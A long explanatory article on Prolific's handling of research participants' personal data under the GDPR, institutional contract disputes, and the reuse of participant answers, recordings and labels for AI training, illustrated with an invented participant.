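# Prolific: participant consent, data protection and the reuse of human data for AI training

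## Who holds participants' data and who must ask for consent

Prolific is a British company whose online platform recruits people to take part in research for pay. Founded in 2014 and based in London, it serves university researchers, market researchers and companies that build AI systems. Prolific's guide for researchers applying for ethics approval describes the standard arrangement, in which a researcher writes a survey in another company's software, such as Qualtrics, and uses Prolific to find and pay participants. Prolific therefore holds participants' names, while the survey software company holds their answers.

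The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's own version, the UK GDPR, govern both. Under these laws, a controller is the person or body that decides why and how to use personal data, and is accountable for that use. A processor handles personal data only on a controller's instructions, under a contract called a data processing agreement. Personal data can be pseudonymised, which means that a code replaces each name and someone with the key can link the data back to a person. If data can no longer reasonably be linked to anyone, it is anonymised and the GDPR does not apply to it.

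Prolific is a data controller and registered with the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on 15 February 2018, according to the ICO's public register entry for *Prolific Academic Ltd*. Each researcher is also a controller for the data they receive or collect.

### An invented participant

Suppose Ruth lives in Leeds and has epilepsy. When she joins Prolific, she gives the company her email address and phone number, proves her identity, and links an account to receive payments. She then answers "About You" questions and reports her diagnosis in one of her answers. Prolific turns such answers into more than 300 filters that researchers use to choose whom to recruit. It does not tell participants whether a particular question will matter to a later study.

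A diagnosis is special category data, the GDPR's term for information on health, ethnicity, religion, politics, sex life and similar matters. The law protects this data more strictly. Prolific's *Data protection and privacy*, a summary for researchers, commits the company to processing it only with the participant's consent. Ruth can withdraw that consent at any time by deleting the answer.

Some months later, a university team sets up a study of sleep in people with epilepsy. The team writes a questionnaire in Qualtrics and applies Prolific's epilepsy filter, and Prolific offers the study to Ruth. She sees its name, description, pay and expected length, then follows the link to Qualtrics and answers the questions there. Prolific can see what the team entered on its platform (the study's name, filters and link) but not Ruth's answers.

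Along with her answers, however, the team receives basic demographic information, her responses to any screening questions used, and her submission history on the platform, according to Prolific's *Participants' personal data*. All of it comes under her Prolific ID, a 24-character code. The team therefore learns her diagnosis, and would even if it deleted her screening responses, because everyone in the file passed the epilepsy filter. Even if the questionnaire asked only about bedtimes, the university would hold health data on every participant.

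| Data about Ruth | Does Prolific have it? | Does the university have it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, phone number, payment details | Yes | No | Prolific |
| Epilepsy diagnosis | Yes, linked to her name | Yes, under her Prolific ID | Each for its own copy |
| Demographics and submission history | Yes, linked to her name | Yes, under her Prolific ID | Each for its own copy |
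| Answers to the sleep survey | No | Yes, in Qualtrics | The university |

Qualtrics, which stores the answers on the university's behalf, would ordinarily be the university's processor.

The middle rows matter most to Ruth. If she deletes her screening answer, she withdraws consent for Prolific's processing, but the university's copy stays where it is, and she has to take that up with the university. The same goes for deletion by inactivity. According to Prolific's *Data protection and privacy/GDPR*, the company closes an account and deletes its data after 14 months without activity, with warning emails at six and twelve months. That clears Prolific's records. How long the university keeps its file depends on what the university decided and told her. (This article too is a summary: where it differs from Prolific's Privacy Notice, the Notice applies.)

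### What the researcher must ask and explain

Ruth's consent to Prolific covers the diagnosis in her profile but not the study, so the university must ask for her consent separately, normally on the first page of the survey. If she refuses, Prolific advises the university to send her to a closing page with a request to return her submission. Returning it frees her place for someone else.

For the consent form itself Prolific gives researchers a list. The form should state:

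- what data the study will collect, with explicit mention of anything sensitive, such as health
- "How the data will be used"
- how the researcher will store the data, and for how long
- how the researcher will maintain the anonymity of responses
- whether anonymised data will go online for other researchers
- how a participant can withdraw her consent and her data
- the legal framework that applies to the data

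The researcher must then ask whether the participant understands and agrees, and store a time-stamped record of the click with the participant's Prolific ID.

AI training is not on the list, so a team that meant to train a model on Ruth's answers would have to recognise for itself that the second item requires disclosing this. A form that promised to use the data "for research purposes" would appear to satisfy that item, but Ruth would not know whether research included building a commercial chatbot. The fifth item comes closest to covering later use, but it concerns other researchers and data without identities. Prolific's separate list for privacy notices is no more specific about AI, but it requires the researcher to explain who is conducting the study, why they want the data and with whom they will share it. An honest explanation would reveal a plan to pass answers to an AI developer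 if the plan existed when Ruth took the survey.

The consent list also has researchers explain how responses will stay anonymous, but then file the consent record under an ID that Prolific can trace to a named person.

### Direct identifiers and the approved exceptions

Prolific tries to remain the only party that can trace participants by forbidding researchers to collect direct identifiers, information that names or locates a person by itself. Prolific's *Can I ask participants for their personal information/identifiers?*, as it stood on 26 November 2026, prohibits asking for names, phone numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, initials, social media and gaming usernames, employers' names and full postcodes, among other things. Researchers may ask for the first letters of a UK postcode or a five-digit US ZIP code. The prohibition applies even if the question is optional or the participant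 is willing to answer. Researchers also may not ask about friends, relatives or colleagues. Approval from a university ethics board does not override these rules, because Prolific's Researcher Terms take precedence.

Prolific can allow a researcher to collect personal data, but the researcher must apply and have permission in writing before starting. A warning in the study details tells participants what the researcher will ask for. Participants can hide all such studies by unticking the "Personal Data (PII)" box in their filters (PII stands for personally identifiable information). If a study asks for identifiers without the warning, Prolific's *Personal information in studies* tells participants to return the study and report it. Even with permission, researchers may not ask for passport details, bank details or account logins.

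Prolific is less clear about which data the exceptions cover. In its rules for researchers, it marks personal email addresses, dates of birth, initials, CVs and employers as available with approval, but not names, phone numbers or home addresses. In its article for participants, it lists names, phone numbers and addresses with dates of birth, initials and employers as things that "most researchers" cannot collect without specific approval. For someone deciding whether to join an approved study, the warning on that study is a better guide than either list.

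Researchers also must not try to identify a participant from Prolific's data or from any other information available to them. Prolific warns that trying to do so may be a crime in some jurisdictions.

### Why a Prolific ID is a pseudonym

Ruth is still not anonymous, because Prolific keeps the link between her ID and her identity. The university's file is therefore pseudonymised, and Prolific tells researchers that such data "is still treated as personal data". Her ID also stays the same across studies, which lets researchers invite the same people back for a second round. Two teams that compared files could match her rows and learn more about her than either knew alone. Free-text answers can also identify a person, a risk that researchers have tested on other data.

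The university might also be able to get her name from Prolific. Prolific tells participants that it withholds direct identifiers from researchers unless there has been fraud, misconduct or a breach of confidentiality. The researcher-side summary, as it stood on 10 June 2026, made participants a promise with no exceptions: "We will not identify you to any researchers".

Whether coded data counts as personal data for someone who lacks the key has been disputed in European law. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on a decision about compensation. It passed some of the comments, identified by codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several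 people complained that they had not been told about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set that annulment aside on 4 September 2025.

Three of its holdings bear on survey data. First, a personal opinion is so closely tied to the person who holds it that it relates to them, and there is no need to examine its content or effects to establish this. Second, pseudonymised data is not personal data for every person in every case, because the coding may effectively prevent anyone other than the controller from identifying people. Third, the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data and is judged from the controller's position, so the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal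 data for Deloitte.

The Court sent the case back to the lower court, and the parties withdrew it on 19 December 2025, so the judgment stands, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025). The dispute arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the Court treated that regulation's definition of personal data as essentially identical to the GDPR's, so the reasoning carries over to the GDPR. The ruling's exact reach is still disputed. The European Commission put its own reading of the ruling into a proposed law, the Digital Omnibus, and the Council of the EU rejected that approach in February 2026, according to Stalla-Bourdillon's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (2026).

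The ruling does not bind UK courts, but another law firm's note, Burges Salmon's *Pseudonymised data*, says it carries persuasive weight with them and with the ICO. The ICO's own position is similar. According to Osborne Clarke's summary in *IT and data*, coded data is personal in the controller's hands but may not be for a recipient who is not reasonably likely to identify anyone using the data it received or other information it has or could obtain.

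Prolific has the key, so it cannot argue that Ruth's rows are not personal data. The university could try to argue that they are not personal data in its hands, but the argument looks weak because it can write to her through Prolific, may learn her name if there is misconduct, and may have further clues if the survey software logs her internet address. Prolific has also told the university to treat the data as personal in any case. A company that obtained the coded answers years later, with no connection to Prolific, would have a better case, and the GDPR might not apply to the file it held. But if the university had planned the transfer when it collected the answers as personal data, it would still have had to tell Ruth under the Court's third holding.

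Britain's Court of Appeal took a similar view of data security in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026). It held that a controller must protect from intruders all data that the controller can link to a person, directly or indirectly, even if the intruder could not, according to *DSG v Information Commissioner*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The case arose under the Data Protection Act 1998, which predates the GDPR. By the same reasoning, Prolific would have to protect a table of IDs and diagnoses as carefully as one that includes names.

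### Identity checks and Authenticity Checks

Prolific has a strong link between each account and a real person because it checks the participant's face against an identity document. A new participant photographs the document and records a short selfie video, turning their head as instructed. Onfido, a company owned by the identity firm Entrust, runs the check and stores the documents. According to Prolific's *Verifying your identity FAQ*, Onfido passes only the person's name, date of birth and the document's country of origin to Prolific, though authorised members of Prolific's support team can open the documents when necessary.

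Prolific rechecks participants' identities without notice. According to its help page *Why have I been asked to recheck my identity?*, a participant has one hour to begin a new face scan and another hour to finish it. If she misses the deadline, she loses access to new studies until she repeats every verification step. If her face does not match, she may not get her account back. Prolific never asks for identification inside a study, so a request there is a sign that something is wrong.

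Researchers can choose to run Authenticity Checks inside a study to look for participants who paste in answers from ChatGPT, or programs that fill in the whole survey. Denison (2025), writing for Prolific in *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research*, explains that the checks run a script within Qualtrics and look for more than 15 patterns of behaviour. One set tracks copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs on free-text questions. A second set covers every type of question and monitors signals such as mouse movement and typing speed. Prolific tells researchers in *What are authenticity checks?* that it does not view the submissions and can access only the result.

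So Prolific does not look at Ruth's answers, but it does learn something about how she gave them and acts on it. According to *What are authenticity checks?*, Prolific's version of the same article for participants, she will get a warning if she is flagged and may be temporarily banned from studies if she is flagged repeatedly. The support team cannot lift or shorten such a ban.

Whether Ruth hears about the monitoring in a particular study depends on the researcher. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, a set of template texts dated 26 March 2026, offers a paragraph for consent forms "If your ethics board requires" that participants know. That condition is too narrow, because Prolific separately requires researchers to tell participants what personal data they will collect, whether or not an ethics board asks for it. A record of Ruth's tab-switching, tied to her ID, is hard to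 describe as anything other than personal data. The template also states that the checks do not automatically affect participants' pay, but it leaves out the warnings and restrictions.

Mistaken flags are a reason to want that disclosure. Prolific says its checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions. In a companion document on data quality, also called Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, it reports that the system catches 78.9% of AI-assisted answers and that fewer than 1% of participants give such answers. If 100 of 10,000 submissions were AI-assisted, the checks would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the 9,900 honest ones, so more than four in ten flags would be mistaken. Prolific's headline figure, that 98.7% of flags are correct, comes from testing and could hold only where AI-written answers were far more common.

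### When Prolific hosts the answers

When a researcher uses Survey Builder, a tool for writing and running surveys inside Prolific, the company holds both participants' names and their answers. It stores the answers on the researcher's behalf, as a processor, and remains the controller of the participant's account. If the sleep study had used Survey Builder, Ruth's name and answers would have been kept apart by law and contract, no longer by technology.

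Prolific's help pages disagree about how common this is and even about who has which role:

- In the template texts of 26 March 2026, Survey Builder is an ordinary option. Prolific describes itself there as a processor for "participant demographic and account data", which contradicts its position everywhere else that it is the controller of account data.
- On a page for suppliers and procurement teams, as it stood on 14 May 2026, Prolific wrote that it does not host studies, apart from a tool in "limited beta". It gave this as its reason for not signing data processing agreements.
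- The researcher-side privacy summary, as it stood on 10 June 2026, described a trial of a short survey feature that could not collect special category data. Prolific promised not to review the responses or use them for its own purposes.
- Prolific's *Setting up a study FAQs*, as it stood on 8 August 2026, limited Survey Builder to five multiple-choice questions and told researchers not to use it for health or other sensitive subjects.
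- The ethics guide, as it stood on 21 November 2026, named Prolific as the processor for Survey Builder answers and placed the required contract terms in a supplement to the Researcher Terms.
- Prolific's *How to create a survey with Survey Builder*, as it stood on 24 November 2026, offered surveys of several pages with free text and file uploads, and contained no mention of a trial.

Prolific probably expanded the tool without updating every page. The November pages are the safer guide for a researcher filling in an ethics form, and the March template needs correcting before anyone pastes it in. The August restriction would not have protected Ruth's diagnosis anyway, because it concerns the questions in a survey. A survey about bedtimes contains no health question, even if Prolific shows it only to people with epilepsy.

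## Universities and a government department test Prolific's terms

Large institutions usually buy services on their own contract terms, which their lawyers have written to suit local law. Researchers who register with Prolific, however, accept its Researcher Terms. Two American universities have published objections to those terms but let staff use the platform with conditions. A British government department bought Prolific's services on the government's terms.

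### The University of Washington

According to the University of Washington's *Prolific user agreement*, a College of Engineering page, Prolific has not accepted the university's standard vendor terms or signed a data privacy agreement. The university's privacy and procurement offices therefore have "major concerns" about Prolific's terms of service and its use of data. The college lets a department use the platform only if the department's chair accepts the risks. Each researcher must then complete a user agreement with terms to reduce those risks.

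The college does not specify on its public pages which uses of data the two offices object to, and refers researchers to a separate policy. In its list of research forms, the University of Washington adds only that the privacy office's concerns cover researchers' data as well as participants'. It is unclear whether AI training is among these concerns.

Prolific answers requests like Washington's on its page for procurement teams. A researcher who lists a study offers participants a contract on Prolific's standard terms, plus any she adds for the study, and Prolific concludes it as agent. Participants also have a contractual assurance that every researcher has accepted the same rules, and Prolific has no way of telling them that one institution is an exception. The standard terms cover matters that a customer's purchasing form would not, such as who is the controller of which data, Prolific's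 role as agent and its tax position. Prolific says that accepting a customer's terms, however suitable, would also invalidate its insurance, which it took out on the basis that all users had agreed to the standard terms.

The argument that every institution should follow the same rules is a good one for rules that protect participants, such as the ban on collecting names, but weaker for clauses that concern only Prolific and the institution. Ruth gains nothing from knowing that every university has promised to cover Prolific's legal costs. The insurance argument may be decisive, but nobody can check it without seeing the policy. Prolific adds that its stance has not yet stopped any of its larger users from proceeding, and Washington's engineers did proceed, though only department by department.

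Prolific says the GDPR does not require a data processing agreement when a study runs on outside software, because Prolific is not a processor in that case.

Prolific's answer is right about what the GDPR requires, but Washington may be asking for something wider. Washington describes a data processing agreement as a way to clarify the purpose and use of personal data and each side's responsibilities, and two controllers could sensibly sign a contract like that. The answer also does little to address the worry about researchers' own data. A processor could use a researcher's contact details only as the university instructed, whereas Prolific, as controller, handles them "for our own business purposes". A privacy office could accept Prolific's account of its legal role and still want written limits.

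### The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse

The University of Wisconsin–La Crosse's objections are mainly about who is liable if something goes wrong. Its business office set them out in an *Assumption of Risk Agreement* (2022), which a department chair must sign before the department buys anything from Prolific.

The office objected first to Prolific's power to change any term at any time by notifying users. Prolific could, for example, add a clause that sent disputes to binding arbitration in another state. Such a clause might waive Wisconsin's sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. The university has no authority to waive that immunity. Arbitrating in another state would also be expensive.

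Prolific changed its terms in July 2023, mainly to deal with requests for audio, images and video in studies. The change affected what researchers could ask of people who had already joined. According to Prolific's *Legal Terms*, existing researchers kept the old terms for studies launched before 6 August, which gave them a month, while the new privacy notice for participants took effect immediately.

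La Crosse's second objection was to the indemnity. The 2022 terms limited Prolific's own liability but required the researcher to cover claims against Prolific arising from the researcher's use of the platform. If a La Crosse researcher leaked Ruth's answers and she sued Prolific, Prolific could ask the researcher to bear the cost. The university says the state cannot indemnify Prolific in this way, and the state's self-insurance would not cover the debt.

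The researcher might also face a lawsuit personally. La Crosse has no university-wide account, so each researcher opens one in their own name, and neither Prolific nor anyone else would necessarily connect that person with the university. If the research fell within the researcher's job, the university would ask Wisconsin's Department of Justice to defend them. But the university does not know whether a claim would proceed against it or the individual, or who would fund a case outside the state. It has no central fund for such costs, so the researcher's department might have to pay. The business office suggests that departments uncomfortable with this look into extra insurance.

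The researcher signs a second form, UW–La Crosse's *Faculty Use Agreement* (2022), accepting the "problematic terms" and the risks. Under the agreement, the researcher must use a university email address, telephone number, postal address and purchasing card, never personal ones. They must also recover any unused money and close the account before it has been inactive for 18 months, when Prolific would start charging monthly fees.

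Other universities do not all share La Crosse's concern about personal payment. James Madison University tells researchers in *Considerations for Prolific and mTurk Participant Payments* that the simplest approach may sometimes be to pay for a study themselves and claim the money back. At La Crosse, that would break the use agreement and remove one sign that the study was university business.

La Crosse's one firm rule about data is that staff must not share anything protected by FERPA or HIPAA without approval from the university system's lawyers. FERPA is the US privacy law for student records, and HIPAA is the one for medical information held by health providers and insurers. The rule would matter if a researcher wanted to upload a list of students or patients, but it would do little to protect Ruth, who gave her diagnosis to Prolific herself.

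In 2022 the university's purchasing staff could not even identify someone at Prolific who could negotiate. Prolific now says it will consider "very limited amendments" where a customer absolutely needs them to meet constitutional or local legal requirements, and it has a standard form for recording them. The form seems to be meant for problems like sovereign immunity and a state's inability to indemnify a company. A state university that still relies on risk agreements like La Crosse's should ask for the amendment before asking its staff to take on the risk. The offer would not help with objections that are only about cost or preference, and for those La Crosse points to competing services that will negotiate but may charge more.

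### The British government's order

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ordered Prolific's services on 23 January 2025, with estimated first-year charges of £1 million. It wanted participants for human uplift studies, according to DSIT's *PRJ_4673 Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025). These studies measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task.

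The contract is a government order form, published as DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025). After a list of government schedules comes the sentence "No other Supplier terms are part of the Order Contract." This is template wording. The same sentence appears in DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) for an unrelated project with the research institute RAND Europe, dated 5 December 2025. The two sides did, however, add special terms written for Prolific's platform, and these take precedence over the rest of the contract. On personal data they agreed that:

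- Each side expects to act as an independent controller, as Prolific and researchers ordinarily do.
- The department may receive demographic information, performance data and screening responses, all in pseudonymised form.
- Both sides will refer to participants only by Prolific ID. The department may not seek direct identifiers or try to identify anyone, and may contact participants only through Prolific's messaging system and only about the study in question.
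- If Prolific processes participants' data on the department's behalf, for example in a managed service, the two sides must agree separate terms in advance.

The identifier rule is stricter on paper than the one for ordinary researchers, because the special terms contain no exception for approved studies.

Independent controllers are unusual in government purchasing. Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, tells buyers in *Joint Schedule 10 (Processing Data)* (2025), a template for other contracts, that the supplier will be a processor "in the vast majority of cases". It warns that making a supplier the controller of a buyer's information can create risks for the buyer. Under DSIT's order with RAND Europe, the two are joint controllers, and the department alone is responsible for informing people and obtaining any consent the law requires.

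An older government template, *Joint Schedule 11 (Processing Data)* (2020), gives examples of when it makes sense for a buyer and supplier to be independent controllers, such as when the supplier provides a standardised service and the buyer cannot instruct it, or when the supplier already controls the data it brings. Prolific fits both examples, so the department's choice supports what Prolific tells universities about its role.

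The same template also sets out duties between independent controllers. Each must tell the other promptly about a data breach and forward misdirected requests from individuals within five working days. Each may use personal data received from the other only for the contract, and may keep it no longer than the contract requires. The template comes from a sister purchasing system, so the clauses in Prolific's order may differ. If they match, the department could not reuse Ruth's screening responses from an uplift study for an unrelated purpose. The limits on use and retention would not cover her answers in the study, because those come from her, not from Prolific.

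The order seems to conflict with Prolific's statement to procurement teams: "We simply can't contract other than on the basis of our standard terms." That statement was still on Prolific's website in May 2026, more than a year after the order. The order leaves out the Researcher Terms altogether, so it is not a limited amendment to them.

Two details complicate the comparison. The supplier in the order is Prolific Research USA Inc, while the procurement page gives the details of Prolific Academic Ltd, the British company. Prolific acknowledges in its *Specialized Participant Terms* that some researchers have contracts with other companies in the group, but the procurement page makes no exception for them. It is also unclear from the order whether the department's staff accepted the Researcher Terms when they registered on the platform. If they did not, participants in the department's studies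 lacked the assurance that every researcher had accepted the same rules, though the ban on identifiers still applied. In the order, neither side explains the difference.

The department raised the order's value to £1.4 million in May 2025 because it could not move technical studies to another supplier midway, according to DSIT's *prj_4673* (2025). In August it agreed a £5 million contract with the same American company for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. DSIT (2025) expected that contract to cover about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, some with as many as 25,000 participants. The award notice contains no data terms.

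The January order is a useful precedent for a university like Washington, because Prolific's group has signed a contract that sets out both sides' data roles without making Prolific a processor. Signing it does not oblige Prolific to offer a similar contract to anyone else.

### What remains for the researcher and the ethics board

Someone still has to decide what participants will learn about a study, whatever the institution signs. Prolific tells participants that it is "not responsible for researchers", although it makes researchers promise to obey the law and Prolific's rules. In its guide to ethics applications, Prolific lets the ethics board decide what information an application needs and whether the research meets the institution's requirements.

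A risk form can't replace that review. The department chair at La Crosse signs once for the current request and all the department's future purchases from Prolific, so the signature can cover studies that nobody has designed yet. The form has no question about what participants will be told or what will happen to their answers. An ethics board that worries about the lack of an agreement with Prolific should also check the university's contract with its survey software company.

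The University of Waterloo in Canada gives researchers more specific instructions. Its *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels* makes them responsible for knowing and following the platform's rules, and for explaining its privacy arrangements in the consent letter. Researchers must tell participants if a study collects Prolific IDs, even temporarily, and Waterloo suggests replacing the IDs with the team's own codes as soon as possible. The university permits online panels only for studies with minimal or no risk, and considers case by case any studies that require health information. A board applying that rule to Ruth's sleep study would need to see the recruitment filters as well as the questionnaire.

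Waterloo's sample wording needs correcting before anyone uses it with Prolific. It says participants' data will be stored temporarily on UK servers, but Prolific says it keeps user data in Belgium, and the survey company may keep the answers elsewhere. It also says the survey collects a worker ID and an IP address but no information that could identify the participant, although Prolific can identify a participant from the ID alone.

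The ethics office at the University of Pittsburgh recommends excluding international respondents unless there is a scientific reason to include them, because crowdsourcing platforms may be unable to give people in the European Economic Area the protections that the board would require. Excluding them may let an American board avoid some questions about the GDPR, but Prolific is a British company and must follow UK data protection law for its American participants too.

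## Data collected for AI from the start

Many of Prolific's customers recruit participants specifically to help build AI systems. A developer may ask them to rank a chatbot's replies, correct its mistakes or record themselves speaking, and then use the results to train or test a model. Because the developer knows how it plans to use the data before recruiting anyone, it can tell participants at the outset.

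### Prolific's case for consent

Prolific stated its position in 2024, when the ICO consulted on how data protection law applies to generative AI. The consultation's first chapter dealt with web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Denison (2024), in *ICO consultation*, summarised the company's response in March. Prolific said that informed consent should drive the collection of training data and that scraping should not be the only tool. It expected scraping to continue because models need so much data, but wanted clear limits on it.

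Prolific has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells access to people who can give consent. The argument may still be right, because a scraper usually has no contact with the people whose posts it copies, while a researcher on Prolific can ask every participant for consent before collecting anything.

The ICO held in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* that developers could rely only on "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for scraping. This ground lets an organisation use personal data without consent unless people's interests and rights outweigh its reasons. Respondents from the creative industries had often suggested consent instead, but the ICO did not adopt it. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the ICO heard that developers have other ways of collecting data.

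By May, Prolific had also responded to the ICO's chapter on purpose limitation, the GDPR rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. According to Denison's updated *ICO consultation* (2024), Prolific wanted the law to allow reuse with guardrails such as pseudonymisation. Pseudonymisation would add little for Prolific's own participants, because researchers already receive their answers under a code. It also serves a different purpose from consent, since it makes participants harder to identify but doesn't tell them that a company is training a chatbot on what they wrote.

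### Labels for AI taskers

Prolific keeps a separate group of participants for skilled AI work. According to Prolific's *AI taskers*, it invites people with high approval rates and strong records on earlier studies to take a two-part test that simulates real AI studies. Those who pass become AI taskers. They still see ordinary studies, but also see others in which they might check a model's output for accuracy or give detailed feedback on it.

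Labels mark the additional studies on AI taskers' dashboards. After their first such study, the label also appears on the page where they manage their submissions. Taskers who change their minds about the work can ignore these studies. Failing the test does not affect a participant's account. The base pay is the same as for other studies, but the tasks are often more complex and typically pay more.

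Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* gives researchers a fuller list of uses. These include creating training data, red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (using people's judgements of a model's answers to adjust the model).

An AI tasker therefore has a fair idea of what her work is for. But the label depends on which group the researcher recruits, and a developer can train a model on anyone's answers. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to learn how annoyed people write could ask 5,000 people to describe an argument with a neighbour. It wouldn't need tested fact-checkers, so it could open the study to everyone.

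Prolific's help pages on AI taskers and on collecting media contain no rule that every study whose answers will train a model must carry a label or notice, so Ruth cannot treat a missing AI label as a sign that nobody will train a model on her answers. The help pages are not the contract that researchers accept, however, so they cannot establish what a researcher must do.

This gap matters in practice because of how Prolific fills some of its specialist groups. It tests people for fact-checking, comparative reasoning and structured writing, but it selects image, video and audio annotators by their experience of such tasks on Prolific. Someone must have annotated images on the platform before they can join the image group. Prolific recommends that group for creating training data, among other uses, so some of the earlier annotation was probably for AI developers too.

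### Faces and voices in AI Task Builder

Prolific also has its own tool for collecting and labelling data, called AI Task Builder. Since June 2026, researchers have been able to use it to collect images, audio and video through Prolific's ordinary interface, as Osbourne (2026) announced for the company in *What's New*. Previously they had to connect their own software or type commands. Osbourne suggests several uses for AI training, including collecting speech samples from people of a chosen background and "egocentric" video, filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Researchers in other fields might ask participants to photograph their surroundings or film themselves exercising.

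Suppose Ruth joins a study for a company building speech recognition software. She reads some sentences aloud, uploads the recording and answers questions about her accent. According to Prolific's *How to collect images, video, and audio with AI Task Builder Collections*, the company can then download an archive of all the recordings and answers. Prolific names the files so that the company can trace each one to a participant and a question.

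Prolific strongly recommends downloading the first 10 to 20 submissions early to check their quality. This is sensible, but copies of Ruth's voice may then leave Prolific while the study is still recruiting. If she later withdraws, the company has to find and delete its own copies, and deleting them will not undo any training that has already used them.

As with Survey Builder, Prolific holds both Ruth's name and what she submitted. It is presumably the researcher's processor for the recordings too, but its guide to media collection does not assign the roles. A university should ask Prolific to confirm them in writing. The university would also have a better case for a data processing agreement than with an ordinary survey, because the study runs on Prolific's own software.

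A recording is also much harder to anonymise than a survey answer. Once a university removes the Prolific ID, the answer "I sleep six hours a night" could have come from thousands of people. But Ruth's colleagues could still recognise her face in a video with no ID attached, and face-search software might match it to photographs online. Her friends would also recognise her voice, though a stranger would be less likely to identify her by it. A researcher could blur the face or alter the voice, but that may destroy the features a developer needs to train a face or speech model.

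A further problem with first-person video is that it could record an address on an envelope or Ruth's flatmate walking through the kitchen, even if Ruth's face never appears.

This also weakens the legal argument about coded data. Even after *EDPS v SRB*, a company that obtained images of faces years later would struggle to argue that it held no personal data.

Prolific's main safeguard is its rule on prior written approval, which also covers video and audio in which participants or other people may be identifiable. Almost any recording of speech could identify the speaker to someone who knows them, so a careful researcher would ask for approval for every voice study. The rule does not mention photographs, but a clear photograph of a face identifies a person at least as well as a recording does, so researchers should not assume that photographs are exempt.

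Prolific's approval addresses only some of Ruth's possible objections. She might learn from the warning on an approved study that it records voices, but not that a developer will train a model on them. She might happily record herself for a linguist but refuse to do so for a company that makes synthetic voices. Approval also cannot replace the consent of her flatmate, who has agreed to nothing.

### How disclosure changes the answers

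There is good evidence that people sometimes behave differently when they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied this effect in *Opting In?* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair offer costs that player money.

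The same three researchers had used the game before. In five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, they told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play. Those participants were consistently more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), a news article from the researchers' university. Prolific's citation site lists the resulting paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, as research that used its platform, but that listing covers only the earlier experiments.

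The new experiments separated three possible causes of the change. People who agree to AI training might differ from those who refuse. Knowing about the training might be enough to affect behaviour, or the change might depend on reading the details. The first experiment varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

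Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who had never heard about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. They had a reason to do so, because they had learned that future participants would deal with the AI they were training.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. That fits the earlier results if the participants in those experiments took in what the researchers told them about the AI. However, the readers in the first experiment chose to read the notice, and people who open an optional notice may already care more about fairness or be more careful. The notice therefore may not account for the whole difference.

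If a developer offers a notice that few people open, most of its participants have agreed to something they know little about. If it persuades everyone to read the notice, its answers may come from people who are deliberately teaching the model. If it leaves reading to chance, it gets a mixture of the two groups without knowing who belongs to which. Treiman and colleagues recommend that developers document these differences and account for them. A developer could at least record who opened the notice.

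Telling participants that their answers will train an AI doesn't necessarily make the answers worse. A company building an AI to negotiate on people's behalf might prefer the judgement of participants who knew the AI would learn from them. A company trying to predict what shoppers do when they aren't thinking about AI would have more reason to worry that disclosure distorts the data. Even then, it should address the distortion in its analysis rather than withhold the information from participants.

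The second experiment compared brief notices with detailed ones. People spent about as long on both, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount with each. A developer therefore takes little risk by adding who will receive the data and what the model is for. But since people spent no longer on the detailed notices, they were probably skimming them, so those facts belong in the opening lines.

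The results also support labelling every AI training study on Prolific, including those open to ordinary participants. In the first experiment, knowing about the training without reading the details made little difference to how people played. A short label on the dashboard should therefore do little damage to the data and would let people who object skip the study. People who rate chatbots or write stories might react differently from people dividing a few dollars, but a developer could test that cheaply.

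### Warnings that depend on the researcher

A label would work only if researchers applied it. Two studies from 2025 examined how researchers use a similar system, the warnings for distressing content. AI developers often need people to work with such content, for example by labelling hate speech, reading messages about self-harm or provoking a chatbot into producing abuse. The studies did not cover disclosure of what happens to the data afterwards, but what participants know about either depends largely on what the researcher chooses to tell them.

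Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, 16 in industry and 7 in universities. Nineteen had used Prolific. The designers had few shared standards for deciding when a task needed a warning or what the warning should contain. One assumed that most workers were used to harmful material from being online. Another worked out with colleagues how much harmful content would be acceptable. Some wrote explicit warnings, and others thought an honest description or a keyword such as "toxicity" was enough.

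The designers' employers rarely enforced any rules. One designer's company had guidelines on informing workers, but the designer expected no consequences for ignoring them. Another designer reused a supervisor's template unchanged. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their work from the stricter rules for research on people.

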